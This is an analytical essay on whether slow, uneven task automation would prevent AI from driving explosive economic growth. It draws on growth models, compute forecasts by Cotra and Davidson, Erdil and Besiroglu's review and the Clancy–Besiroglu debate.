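# Slow task automation as an objection to AI-driven explosive growth

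## The objection and what it must show

World output grows by about 3% a year. Some economists and AI researchers think that advanced AI could cause explosive growth, raising that rate about tenfold, to 30% a year or more. Their main argument is that AI could remove the limit that labour places on growth. An economy can turn part of its output into more machines and buildings, but not into more workers. If AI systems could do people's work, the economy could also turn output into more AI workers, which would raise output further and develop new technology. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, traced this feedback loop through a range of growth models and used 30% a year as the threshold for explosive growth. One objection is that even if AI eventually does all this work, automation might take so many decades that the gain, however large, is spread too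 thinly for growth to reach 30% in any year.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, revised July 2024) weighs this objection alongside eight others and remains the fullest statement of it from people who reject it. Experts still disagree widely about the underlying claim. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years, with forecasters who think growth above 30% a year is plausible. Most economists are closer to Acemoglu's view. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, the median economist expected US growth of about 2.5% a year, and only 3.5% in a scenario where, by 2030, AI outperforms all software engineers and robots do nearly all industrial tasks. Slow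 and uneven diffusion was among the reasons they gave. The growth theorist Charles Jones also expects modest effects on growth for a decade or two, even with very fast progress in AI, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

### Definitions

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive in any year when gross world product, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year, exceeds 130% of its highest earlier level. If the earlier peak was 100, output has to pass 130, so a rebound from 60 to 90 after a disaster would not count, even though it is a 50% rise.

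Much of the argument depends on how well one kind of work can substitute for another. In Davidson's example of a cheese sandwich, machines may make the bread and cheese at any speed, but if a person still has to assemble the sandwiches, that person's speed limits how many get made. Such tasks are complements, meaning that more of one adds little without more of the other.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which producers shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At σ = 0.5, a 10% fall in the price of one input raises its use relative to the other by only about 5%, so its share of spending falls. Any value below 1 means the inputs are complements. Production functions, the formulas that relate inputs to output, usually express σ through a substitution parameter, ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. A σ of 0.5 gives a ρ of −1, and a σ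 of 1/3 gives a ρ of −2. A more negative ρ means stronger complementarity.

Suppose, for example, that output depends equally on two tasks and ρ is −1. Increasing one task tenfold while holding the other fixed raises output by 82%, and no further increase in that task can quite double output. At ρ = −2, even an unlimited increase in that task would raise output by only 41%.

The remaining term is the level effect, a one-time rise in output as opposed to a lasting rise in its growth rate. A country that grows at 2% a year and adopts a technology that makes everything 50% more productive ends up 50% richer, and then grows at 2% again. While the change is under way, though, growth is faster, and a large enough level effect over a short enough time would be explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the size of the effect with a simple model in which AI cheaply automates all tasks except a fraction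 f. Output then rises by the factor

$$f^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$$

With f = 0.1 and ρ = −1, the factor is 100. A tenfold gain comes from moving everyone who used to do the other nine tenths of the tasks to the remaining tenth, and another tenfold gain comes from the abundance of what the machines produce. The formula overstates the gain somewhat because it treats machine input on automated tasks as unlimited. If AI contributed only nine times the existing input on each task, output could rise tenfold at most, even with every task automated. The result is also sensitive to the two parameters. With a quarter of tasks left to people and ρ = −2, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider pessimistic, the factor falls to 8.

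### The case for a slow transition

The model does not determine how long the rise takes, and Erdil and Besiroglu concede that it could be slow enough that growth is not explosive in any single year. The slow-automation objection gives a reason to expect this. AI needs far more computation and data for some tasks than for others, and developers can accumulate both only gradually. If the distribution of these requirements is wide, or has a long tail of very demanding tasks, AI will take over the easy tasks early and reach the hardest only after computation has grown by many further orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Decades might separate the first visible effect on the economy from full automation, the point at which machines can do every economically useful task at a competitive cost.

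Physical work may be slow to automate. A general-purpose robot that can cope with a building site or a kitchen may need far more computation, data and research than a system that drafts documents, and the economy cannot do without either kind of workplace. In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy made a broader case based on what he calls "a billion little bottlenecks". Much of what workers know is not recorded in any form that a machine can read, so an AI system with a robot body might have to learn a trade at the speed of a human apprentice, because the data would arrive no faster. Crops take a season to grow, and researchers have to wait for diseases to progress and for rockets to be built and launched. Clancy doubts that any one of these obstacles would prevent explosive growth, and his argument relies on their accumulation across different sectors.

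History gives the objection some support. Machines have taken over work on docks, on assembly lines and in calculation, yet growth per person in the United States has stayed near 2% a year for more than a century. Clancy explains this with a model in which machines take over 1% of research tasks each year. That frees 1% of researchers for the remaining tasks, but innovation also becomes 1% harder each year, and the two effects cancel. Davidson thinks explosive growth is plausible, but agrees that AI that merely continued the past pace of automation would give no particular reason to expect it. Besiroglu replied to Clancy that earlier machines each automated a small segment of production and required costly changes around them, whereas sufficiently general AI could take over many tasks at once. This is a good reason to expect a break with the past once such AI exists. It is a weaker reason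 to expect general AI to arrive soon after narrow systems, and defenders of the objection deny that it will.

Erdil and Besiroglu separate the slow-automation objection from the objection that regulation will hold AI back. Both would spread the gain over a long period, but slow automation is caused by AI systems themselves rather than by how people respond to them. Clancy's list mixes the two by also including professional licences, drug trials and planning permission. The cause affects how the delay might end. Rules vary between countries, and Davidson argues that explosive growth would need only one country willing to remove its bottlenecks. A shortage of data for training robots would slow every country, though more computation and research could overcome it without any change in the law.

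Slow adoption by firms is another cause, and it fits neither description well. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), electricity took 40 years to be integrated into the economy, and computers took 20. Many of the economists in the survey had such delays in mind. These delays would lengthen the transition, but they are not evidence that the hardest tasks need vastly more computation than the easiest.

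### How slow is slow enough

Erdil and Besiroglu illustrate the objection with a rise in gross world product of four orders of magnitude, or 10,000-fold, spread evenly over 80 years. That works out at about 12% a year, well short of 30%. The same calculation gives the break-even duration, the time over which an even rise by a total factor F amounts to exactly 30% a year:

$$\frac{\ln F}{\ln 1.3}$$

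The threshold transition length is about 35 years for a 10,000-fold rise and 17.6 years for a 100-fold rise. A shorter transition must include at least one explosive year, however the growth is distributed, but a longer one need not.

| Total rise in output | Break-even duration | Yearly growth if spread evenly over 40 years | Yearly growth if spread evenly over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 8.8 years | 5.9% | 2.9% |
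| 100-fold | 17.6 years | 12.2% | 5.9% |
| 1,000-fold | 26.3 years | 18.9% | 9.0% |
| 10,000-fold | 35.1 years | 25.9% | 12.2% |

These figures count all growth during the transition. If the AI gain comes on top of the 3% a year the economy would have grown without AI, the break-even durations lengthen to about 40 years for a 10,000-fold gain and 20 years for a 100-fold gain.

The size of the gain therefore matters as much as the delay. For the objection to work, the transition must take well over a generation if AI is expected to multiply output by 10,000, but only about eight years if the expected gain is eightfold. In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu argued that automation would have to take on the order of a century. If the gain is spread evenly over the transition, the objection doesn't need that long. Besiroglu estimated that automating three quarters of tasks would raise output by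 one or two orders of magnitude, and a 100-fold rise over 30 years is only 17% a year. That is too slow to meet even the threshold in that debate, which was lower but required growth of roughly 20% a year for a full decade.

However, an even spread is a strong assumption, especially since the definition requires only one year of growth above 30%. Output that grew by 6% a year for 60 years and then by 33% a year for 20 would also rise about 10,000-fold in 80 years, and growth would be explosive throughout the last two decades. Even a path with 79 years of 12% growth and one year just above 30% would count as explosive. So a defender of the objection has to show both that the transition will be long and that growth will be spread fairly evenly across it, with no late surge.

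A slow transition also does not determine how fast the economy grows afterwards. Once AI can do every task, the feedback loop between output and AI labour can operate fully, and most of the models that Erdil and Besiroglu examine then predict explosive growth for as long as AI workers are cheap and other inputs can keep up. Late full automation would be enough to rule out explosive growth this century, but a sceptic who wants to rule it out altogether would need a further argument against those models.

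Even if the objection succeeds, economic growth would still be extraordinary. A transition spread evenly over 80 years would have the whole world growing at 12% a year, faster than the roughly 10% China sustained while catching up with richer countries. That rate is within the 10–15% a year that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested AI could bring, according to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*.

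### The verdict of the 2023 review

Erdil and Besiroglu call the objection internally coherent and more compelling than most of the others, but judge it "unlikely" to block explosive growth, which on their scale means a probability of 10–33%. They give the same rating to regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, the difficulty of making AI systems behave as intended, and errors in economic statistics, so the rating alone does not show that they take slow automation more seriously than those objections. But *Explosive Growth from AI*, their summary of the work published by Epoch AI, the research group where both worked, lists the possibility that automation could take a century or more among the strongest arguments against explosive growth, along with regulation and the problem of aligning AI with its users' intentions.

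If the five objections labelled "unlikely" were independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeded would be between about 41% and 86%. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against this calculation because the objections share underlying causes, such as strong complementarity between tasks, and so tend to succeed or fail together. Overall, they estimate that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, given AI that can do most or all tasks in the economy, and they list the pace of automation among the main uncertainties. In the debate, on the stricter definition, Clancy put the probability at 10–20% and Besiroglu put it at 65%.

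That overall estimate assumes that AI will be able to do nearly all tasks within this century, which excludes part of the objection. An 80-year transition that began in 2023 would end in 2103, so the assumption rules out the longest delays. Without it, the probability of explosive growth must be lower, unless such AI is certain to arrive this century.

Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons to think the objection is unlikely to succeed. First, they argue that full automation needs more computation than AI needs to have its first noticeable economic effect, but not enough more to cause a delay of 80 years. Second, they argue that when tasks are complements, automating the last of them adds far more to output than automating the first, so even a slow and steady transition would end in a burst of growth.

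## How long full automation would take

The length of the transition depends on how much further AI has to advance after its first noticeable effect on the economy, and on how fast it advances. Erdil and Besiroglu measure this progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new training method gets the same result from a tenth of the arithmetic, effective compute rises tenfold on the same chips. The effective compute gap is the factor by which effective compute has to grow between AI's first noticeable economic effect and full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu put the largest plausible gap in the detailed forecasts at about ten orders of magnitude, and argue that cheaper hardware, better algorithms and bigger budgets would together close even that gap fairly quickly. They therefore consider a delay of 80 years implausible, and 30 to 40 years the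 longest plausible transition.

The review does not show how ten orders of magnitude turn into 30 or 40 years, but trends it cites elsewhere make the range easy to reconstruct. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years. On a fixed budget, that improvement alone would take 83 years to close the gap. Adding algorithmic progress at the slower of the two rates the review cites, a doubling every 16 months, cuts this to 29 years, still with no growth in spending. An 80-year delay therefore requires two strong assumptions, that budgets stay flat and that algorithms stop improving.

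Even a transition of 30 to 40 years may be slow enough to prevent explosive growth. If a 10,000-fold gain is spread evenly, output grows 36% a year over 30 years or 26% a year over 40, so only the shorter transition passes the 30% threshold. A 100-fold gain stays well below the threshold in both cases. Erdil and Besiroglu's limit rules out their own 80-year example but does not answer the objection, and they admit that their replies to it "are not decisive". The argument from computation is much stronger if the real transition would be far shorter than the limit.

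### Where the gap estimates come from

The review points to two forecasts, by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computation would have been enough, with the algorithms of 2020, to train a "transformative" model, one that could speed up economic growth tenfold. Her main approach started from the human brain. She assumed that the model would perform about 10^16 arithmetic operations per second of its experience, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The total then follows from

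$$\text{training operations} = F \times H \times K P^{0.8}$$

where F is the number of operations per second, P is the number of parameters, and K P^0.8 is the number of training examples, with K at about 1,700. H is the horizon length, which is roughly how many seconds of experience the model needs before it can tell whether it did well. For predicting the next word, that may be about a second. For learning to run a research project, it could be a year or more.

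Nearly all the spread in this approach comes from the horizon length, H. With Cotra's central values, a one-second horizon requires about 6.5 × 10^30 operations and a one-year horizon about 2 × 10^38, close to her median estimates for the versions that need the least and most computation. She expected short-horizon models to automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of valuable labour, including customer service, routine coding and repetitive factory work. A transformative model might need a much longer horizon, because it might have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, an ability that evolution shaped over generations lasting months or years. If short horizons are enough for the first few per cent of work but the rest needs long ones, her figures imply a gap of about seven orders of magnitude in computation. This gap is an inference, since Cotra was estimating the requirements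 for a transformative model, not how much more computation it would need than partial automation.

She also gave reasons the horizon might be shorter. People can reward a model for steps that tend to lead to good results later, and a model can combine short pieces of reasoning into a long plan.

Cotra told the podcast AXRP (2021) that her overall estimate of the training computation spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. That range describes uncertainty about the finishing point, not the size of the gap, but it does weaken the idea that the gap is at most ten orders. In the most demanding of her scenarios, training takes as much computation as all the animal brains in evolutionary history performed, almost 20 orders of magnitude more than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020. She gave this scenario a probability of about 10%, and gave another 10% to requirements higher still. If AI began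 to affect the economy at roughly its present scale and the last tasks needed as much computation as evolution used, the gap would be well over ten orders.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how much more effective compute it would take to train AI that could perform all cognitive tasks than AI that could readily perform 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, with anything from about one to eight plausible.

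Davidson describes the evidence as weak, and it gives conflicting estimates of the gap in training computation between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of human brains suggest about two. A 10% larger brain goes with roughly five more IQ points, and Davidson extrapolates "heroically" to a gain of 120 points for a brain ten times larger. Differences in horizon length suggest a wider gap, of more than five orders of magnitude if 20% of tasks need only ten-second horizons and the rest need a month. The practical difficulty of automating part of a job suggests a narrower one, because an AI system good enough to take over a fifth of someone's work without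 disruption may be nearly good enough to take over all of it.

Davidson's upper bound of about nine orders of magnitude is uncertain because it assumes that 10^27 operations would be too few to automate 20% of cognitive work and that 10^36, his median, would be enough to automate all of it. A higher requirement for full automation would raise the bound. His starting point also comes later than Erdil and Besiroglu's, since AI that could do a fifth of cognitive work could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Starting at 1% of tasks would add perhaps two orders of magnitude, bringing the top of his range to ten.

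Davidson estimated how many years the gap would take to close by simulating growth in spending, hardware and algorithms, including AI's help with its own development. The median time from 20% to 100% automation was 2.9 years. A tenth of simulations took less than 0.8 years, a tenth took more than 12.5, and the 99th percentile was 28. These results exclude simulations in which full automation comes after 2100, so they leave out some of the long delays that the objection predicts. The simulations also omit physical work, data shortages and the time firms take to adopt AI. After a rough allowance for lags and other omissions, Davidson's own 90th percentile was 20 years.

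*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, objects that the rate and ceiling of AI's contribution to research are very uncertain and dominate the output of Davidson's model. But his best-guess scenario takes about 12 years without any contribution from AI, instead of five, so this uncertainty matters less for the slow-automation objection than it might seem. A set of slides on Davidson's work, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds*, gives a conservative case in which a gap of eight orders of magnitude takes 16 years.

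### How fast effective compute is growing

Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute to grow more slowly than it has. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), they assumed it would grow about 3.6-fold a year, while data from Epoch AI show 10.7-fold growth. Physical computation grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, compared with the 1.3 times they had assumed. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, a task on which researchers had already made the easy gains, and then lowered its figure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also puts growth in effective training compute at about tenfold a year.

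Growth may be faster still at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, effective computation would grow 15-fold a year and cross ten orders of magnitude in eight and a half years.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Basis | Time to cross four orders | Time to cross ten orders |
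|---|---|---|---|
| 15-fold | Frontier training runs and algorithms | 3.4 years | 8.5 years |
| 10.7-fold | Epoch AI data, as Astral Codex Ten reports them | 3.9 years | 9.7 years |
| 7.5-fold | Chip sales and algorithms | 4.6 years | 11.4 years |
| 3.6-fold | Cotra's and Davidson's assumption | 7.2 years | 18 years |
| 1.9-fold | Rate implied by a 35-year crossing | 14 years | 35 years |
| 1.3-fold | Rate implied by an 80-year crossing | 32 years | 80 years |

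The chip figure comes from an October 2026 estimate by Epoch AI. The computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Chip sales are a rough proxy for progress in training, because they count new capacity across the whole industry and developers also use chips to run models for customers. The leading labs use a minority of the world's AI computing power, but their share has been rising. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the global stock tripled in 2025. The capacity of the largest single data centre is arguably a better guide to the largest possible training run. According to Epoch AI, it has doubled every seven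 months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. But full automation also requires enough chips to run AI workers in place of people, and the industry total is the relevant figure for that.

Training computation for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). But much of this growth has come from spending, which cannot keep multiplying. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. If its spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would pass $10 trillion a year in four years, around a tenth of annual world output.

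Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year for four more years and spending then stops growing. The first four years cover 4.7 of the ten orders of magnitude. If hardware prices and algorithms keep improving at the rates above, the rest takes another nine years, for a total of 13. If algorithmic progress also drops to the 30% a year that Cotra and Davidson assumed, the total rises to 27 years. Such a drop is plausible because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, and a freeze in spending would limit their experiments too.

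Based on computation alone, the transition could take 30 years or more, but only if the gap is near the top of the range and the slowdown is severe. With Davidson's central estimate of a four-order-of-magnitude gap, the transition would be complete before the slowdown began.

A fast transition to full automation does not guarantee explosive growth either. If full automation raised output only tenfold over the 9.7 years in the table, output would grow by an average of 27% a year.

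### Physical work and missing data

The calculation so far assumes that AI lacks only effective compute. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves name robotics as the most plausible source of a long delay, and *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) gives a numerical example of such a delay. The paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that perception and movement, which people find effortless, take far more computation than logic or mathematics. In Bara's illustrative economy, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as replacing an hour of cognitive work. AI automates the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92.

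A transition this slow would support the objection, but the 92 years come largely from assuming that the world's AI computing capacity grows by only 22% a year. Physical automation in the example requires capacity to grow by eight orders of magnitude. If capacity tripled every year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, that growth would take 17 years.

The starting point also looks wrong. Bara sets the world's capacity at 10^22 operations per year, but a single Nvidia H100 chip performs that many in about a month at the peak speed Erdil and Besiroglu quote. 10^22 would be a reasonable figure for operations per second, and it would put the example's economy within a factor of about three of the capacity needed to automate its physical work. But that economy has only about half a million full-time workers, and the world has several thousand times as many. With both figures corrected, capacity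 must still grow by roughly four orders of magnitude, which would take eight to nine years if the stock keeps tripling each year.

Bara's example is about the cost of running robots, but the stronger case for delay is about how they learn. Developers could train language models on text that people had already written, but there is no comparable store of recorded physical skill. Simulation can supply some of the missing training data. Cotra expected it to help with repetitive factory work such as tying knots and painting, and pointed to a robot that OpenAI had trained partly in simulation to handle a Rubik's cube. A repair in an unfamiliar house is much harder to simulate. Bara also allows for physical tasks that no amount of computation can automate. Such tasks would prevent full automation, whereas the slow-automation objection only requires that it be delayed.

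In their debate, Clancy and Besiroglu disagreed about how much greater intelligence could speed up this kind of learning. Clancy had argued that tests in the physical world take time however clever the researcher is. Besiroglu replied that with a thousand times as much thought going into research, people would design better experiments and run many of them at once. Engineers could launch tens or hundreds of rocket designs almost simultaneously, instead of launching one, watching it explode and trying again a year later. AI could also learn more from earlier drug trials and replace some tests with simulations. Clancy found these replies speculative. Parallel testing seems likely to help a lot with rockets, because engineers can vary the design and see the result in minutes. It helps less with a treatment whose effects take ten years to appear, because a thousand simultaneous trials would still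 last ten years.

They also disagreed about incentives. Besiroglu expected cheap cognitive work to make the remaining physical work relatively more valuable, so investors would concentrate on automating it. Clancy answered that rising wages had given investors the same incentive for a century, and research spending had risen, but growth had not accelerated. He added that growth had also not accelerated when the computing power used to train AI increased 100-million-fold over the previous decade. That last point is weaker than it sounds, because if AI has little economic effect until it reaches some level of ability, a long rise below that level would not show up in the growth figures.

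Besiroglu's own forecast was less precise than Davidson's. He expected enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks to arrive "no more than a few decades" after enough to automate the first 20%. Even if this took only two decades, a 100-fold gain spread evenly over that time would mean growth of about 26% a year, slightly below 30%.

### From capability to use

Early in the 2020s, AI systems could do tasks that take a person seconds. In its 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten reported, based on measurements by the evaluation group METR, that they had reached tasks of several hours and were approaching tasks of a full day. This is some evidence for a narrower gap, because developers achieved it with far less computation than the about 2 × 10^34 operations that Cotra's formula gives for a brain-sized model with an hour-long training horizon. Long tasks evidently do not always require equally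 long training horizons.

AI systems that can do long tasks in a test may still be unable to do a job, and firms also have to adopt them. Davidson counts a task as automatable once organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them. Many would not, and some would first have to replace buildings and equipment. If developers crossed the effective compute gap in ten years and firms then took another 20 to automate the last tasks, as long as computers took to spread, the transition would last 30 years. That would not require unusual difficulty in robotics or a slowdown in computing. A 100-fold gain spread evenly over 30 years would stay below the threshold, though a 10,000-fold gain would still exceed it.

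## Whether growth would come at the end

The second reason for rejecting the objection is that the last tasks automated add far more to output than the first. This would hold even if the transition took much longer than 40 years. Erdil and Besiroglu imagine that each year machines take over another 1% of the tasks people could do in 2020, so that full automation takes a century. Growth would be slow at first and extremely fast towards the end. If full automation is possible at all, they find it hard to construct a scenario without explosive growth.

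### Why the last tasks are worth the most

The argument rests on the level-effect formula. Erdil and Besiroglu derive it from an economy that combines a continuum of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1:

$$Y = A\left(\int_0^1 I_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here I_i is the input devoted to task i, A is productivity, and ρ is negative because the tasks are complements. With a fixed total input I, output is highest when every task gets the same amount, which gives Y = AI. Now let machines supply unlimited input to all tasks except a fraction f. Because ρ is negative, the terms for those tasks shrink to zero and no longer limit output. The original inputs all move to the remaining tasks, each of which receives I/f, so that

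$$Y = A\left(f\left(\frac{I}{f}\right)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho} = AI\,f^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$$

At ρ = −1 the multiplier is 1/f². Automating the first 10% of tasks therefore raises output by 23%, while going from 80% to 90% raises it fourfold, from 25 to 100 times the original level.

As f approaches zero, the formula gives infinite output, so it cannot describe the end of the transition. To avoid this problem, a chart in the review is based on the assumption that full automation raises output 100-fold in total. It shows how that gain is spread over the course of automation for different values of ρ, including −0.5 and −5. The more negative ρ is, the later the growth comes, though late growth is not necessarily explosive.

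### A century of steady automation

The following example is a reconstruction based on the review's model, and its numbers are not the review's own. Machines take over 1% of the original tasks each year for 100 years. Each task becomes B times as productive once automated, and inputs can move freely between tasks. Output relative to its starting level is then

$$\left(f + (1-f)\,B^{\rho/(1-\rho)}\right)^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$$

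This equals 1 before automation begins and B when it is complete. If B is infinite, it reduces to the review's formula.

| ρ | First-year growth, 100-fold gain | Final-year growth, 100-fold gain | Final-year growth, 10,000-fold gain | Smallest total gain that makes the final year explosive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.4% | 11% | 75% | about 1,040-fold |
| −1 | 1.8% | 19% | 296% | about 225-fold |
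| −2 | 1.4% | 32% | about 1,200% | about 90-fold |
| −5 | 1.2% | 57% | about 4,100% | about 49-fold |

Most of the growth comes late. At ρ = −2 and a 100-fold gain, output rises only 2.6-fold in the first 50 years and another 38-fold in the next 50. But growth exceeds 30% only in the final year, and just barely. For even one year of explosive growth, ρ has to be about −1.8 or lower, or about −1.5 if the economy also grows by 3% a year for other reasons. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that values of ρ below −2 may be implausible. With the gain assumed in their chart, their reply therefore works only if complementarity is close to the limit of what they find plausible.

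A larger gain makes the reply much stronger. On a steady schedule, the 10,000-fold rise over 80 years in Erdil and Besiroglu's illustration would nearly double output in the final year even at ρ = −0.5. They have some reason to expect a gain of this size. They consider it realistic that people insist on human labour for only 5–10% of tasks and that σ is about 0.7, and with these values their formula gives a rise of roughly 1,000- to 10,000-fold.

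A shorter transition also makes growth faster. According to Epoch AI's summary of the review, substantial automation over forty years would probably produce highly accelerated growth. With a 100-fold gain over 40 years, growth in the final year is 50% at ρ = −1 and just under 30% at ρ = −0.5.

### How strongly tasks complement each other

Erdil and Besiroglu take their plausible range of ρ from *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), an analysis of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. They use a range for σ of 0.45 to 0.87, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly −1.2 to −0.15. Within this range, a century of steady automation with a 100-fold gain never produces a year of explosive growth, and the highest annual growth is 22%. At the weak end of the range, near ρ = −0.15, even a 10,000-fold gain leaves final-year growth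 below 20%.

Other evidence points to stronger complementarity. Havranek, Gechert and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. They attribute the high average to publication bias, comparisons between countries, and studies that omit one of the conditions for firms' choice of capital. Without these problems the mean is 0.3, which corresponds to a ρ of −2.3. With a 100-fold gain, that value would raise final-year growth to 36%.

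Both reviews measure how easily capital substitutes for labour, but the growth model depends on how easily one task substitutes for another. These can differ because capital replaces labour partly by taking over tasks, so neither figure is enough to determine whether growth would come at the end.

Strong complementarity also weakens the case for explosive growth. With a tenth of tasks left to people, output rises 100-fold at ρ = −1 but only 27-fold at ρ = −2.3. The lower ρ is, the more the late burst depends on machines taking over the last tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) draws a less optimistic conclusion from the same logic, that the large gains are delayed because growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links (essential tasks that stay slow or costly).

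### Workers and machines in the wrong place

The steady-automation example assumes that inputs move to the tasks that limit output. At ρ = −1 and with a 100-fold gain, the last 1% of tasks would use about 9% of all inputs just before automation is complete. If workers could not move between tasks, those last tasks would limit output more, and growth in the final year would be 99% instead of 19%.

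If machines are scarce, the growth from automation comes before the last tasks are automated. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which people can do every task and capital can do only the automated ones. Automating another task raises output only while there is more capital per automated task than labour per remaining task. Once the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labour, further automation adds nothing until the economy has built more machines. With ten units of capital per unit of labour, full automation makes output 11 times what it would be with no automation, but automating the last 9% of tasks contributes none of that rise.

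If the economy has 99 units of capital per unit of labour from the start, full automation again yields a 100-fold gain. When machines take over 1% of the tasks a year, Korinek and Suh's equations imply that growth at ρ = −1 peaks at about 11% roughly a decade before automation is complete, then fades to zero. At ρ = −2 the peak is 19%. With enough capital for a 10,000-fold gain, growth passes 30% even at ρ = −0.5, where it peaks at 39%.

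A real economy would keep investing, so growth would continue after the last task was automated. But the speed of the late burst of growth would depend on how fast the economy could build machines. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world's computing hardware at the time they wrote could run at most 100 million simulated workers, and the world has about 3.5 billion human workers. Reaching 99 simulated workers per human worker would take a few thousand times as much hardware. At the recent pace of tripling every year, that would take seven or eight years, which is a small part of a century-long transition but most of a ten-year one.

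### Automating a constant share of what remains

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones consider a schedule in which machines take over a constant fraction θ of the tasks that people still do each year, rather than a steady 1% of the original tasks. At θ = 1%, machines have taken over 63% of tasks after a century and 99% after about 460 years. The automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it.

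In this model, automation makes labour more effective by concentrating it on fewer tasks, and the multiplier is the same f^((1−ρ)/ρ) as in the level-effect formula. When f falls at the rate θ, the multiplier grows at the rate

$$\theta\,\frac{1-\rho}{-\rho}$$

At ρ = −1, a θ of 1% gives growth of 2% a year. Each halving of the remaining tasks quadruples the effectiveness of labour, as the case for a late burst of growth requires, but takes 69 years. The rising value of the last tasks and the slowing pace of automation offset each other exactly, so growth stays at 2%.

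Aghion and colleagues simulate this economy for 500 years. Growth settles at 2%, and the share of income going to capital rises from zero to about a third. Workers keep the other two thirds while doing a shrinking fraction of the tasks, because the tasks they still do are essential and expensive. Applying the same automation schedule to research also gives steady growth, since a fixed number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

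The path resembles the past century, in which machines kept taking over work and growth did not accelerate. But it requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. If existing machines also improve, as tractors did, growth is generally no longer balanced, and either the growth rate or capital's share of income tends to rise over time. Aghion and colleagues regard this as a shortcoming of the example.

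A high enough θ could in principle make growth explosive on this schedule too. At ρ = −1, θ would have to be about 13% a year. But Aghion and colleagues note in a footnote, crediting the economist Pascual Restrepo, that such steady growth requires θ not to be too large for the economy's investment rate. Output can keep pace with increasingly effective labour only if capital grows as fast. Suppose the economy invests a fraction s of its output and capital wears out at the rate δ. Even with every task automated, a unit of capital produces only A units of output a year, so capital can grow at a rate of at most sA − δ.

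If labour's effectiveness grows faster than that, capital becomes the bottleneck. Its share of income approaches 100%, and output becomes proportional to capital. Economists call this an "AK" model, where K is capital and A is the yearly output per unit of capital. Faster automation then no longer speeds up long-run growth. With a quarter of output invested and 5% depreciation, 30% growth would require machines to produce about 1.25 times their own value every year.

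Korinek and Suh work out this case for households that choose how much to save. They set A and σ both at 0.5, which caps long-run growth at 18% a year. Growth reaches that cap when θ is 9%, and a higher θ leaves long-run growth unchanged. The cap holds only while A is constant. Aghion and colleagues show that once machines do everything, the growth rate rises with A, so continued technical progress would eventually push growth past any threshold.

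### Whether there is a last task

The late burst of growth requires that the last task is automated at some finite date. Korinek and Suh relate this to the distribution of task complexity, which they measure by the computation a machine needs to perform a task. In their model, machines can do every task whose complexity is below a frontier I, which grows exponentially at rate g, so that I = I₀e^(gt).

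Suppose first that complexity has no upper limit and follows a Pareto distribution, a standard description of long tails. The fraction of tasks more complex than i is then i^(−λ), where a smaller λ means a thicker tail. Putting the frontier in place of i gives the fraction that machines cannot yet do:

$$f = I^{-\lambda} = I_0^{-\lambda}e^{-\lambda g t}$$

This fraction falls at the constant rate λg. A Pareto tail and exponential growth in computation therefore produce the schedule that Aghion and colleagues assumed, with θ = λg. Korinek and Suh's "business-as-usual" simulation sets λg at 1% and yields growth of about 2% a year.

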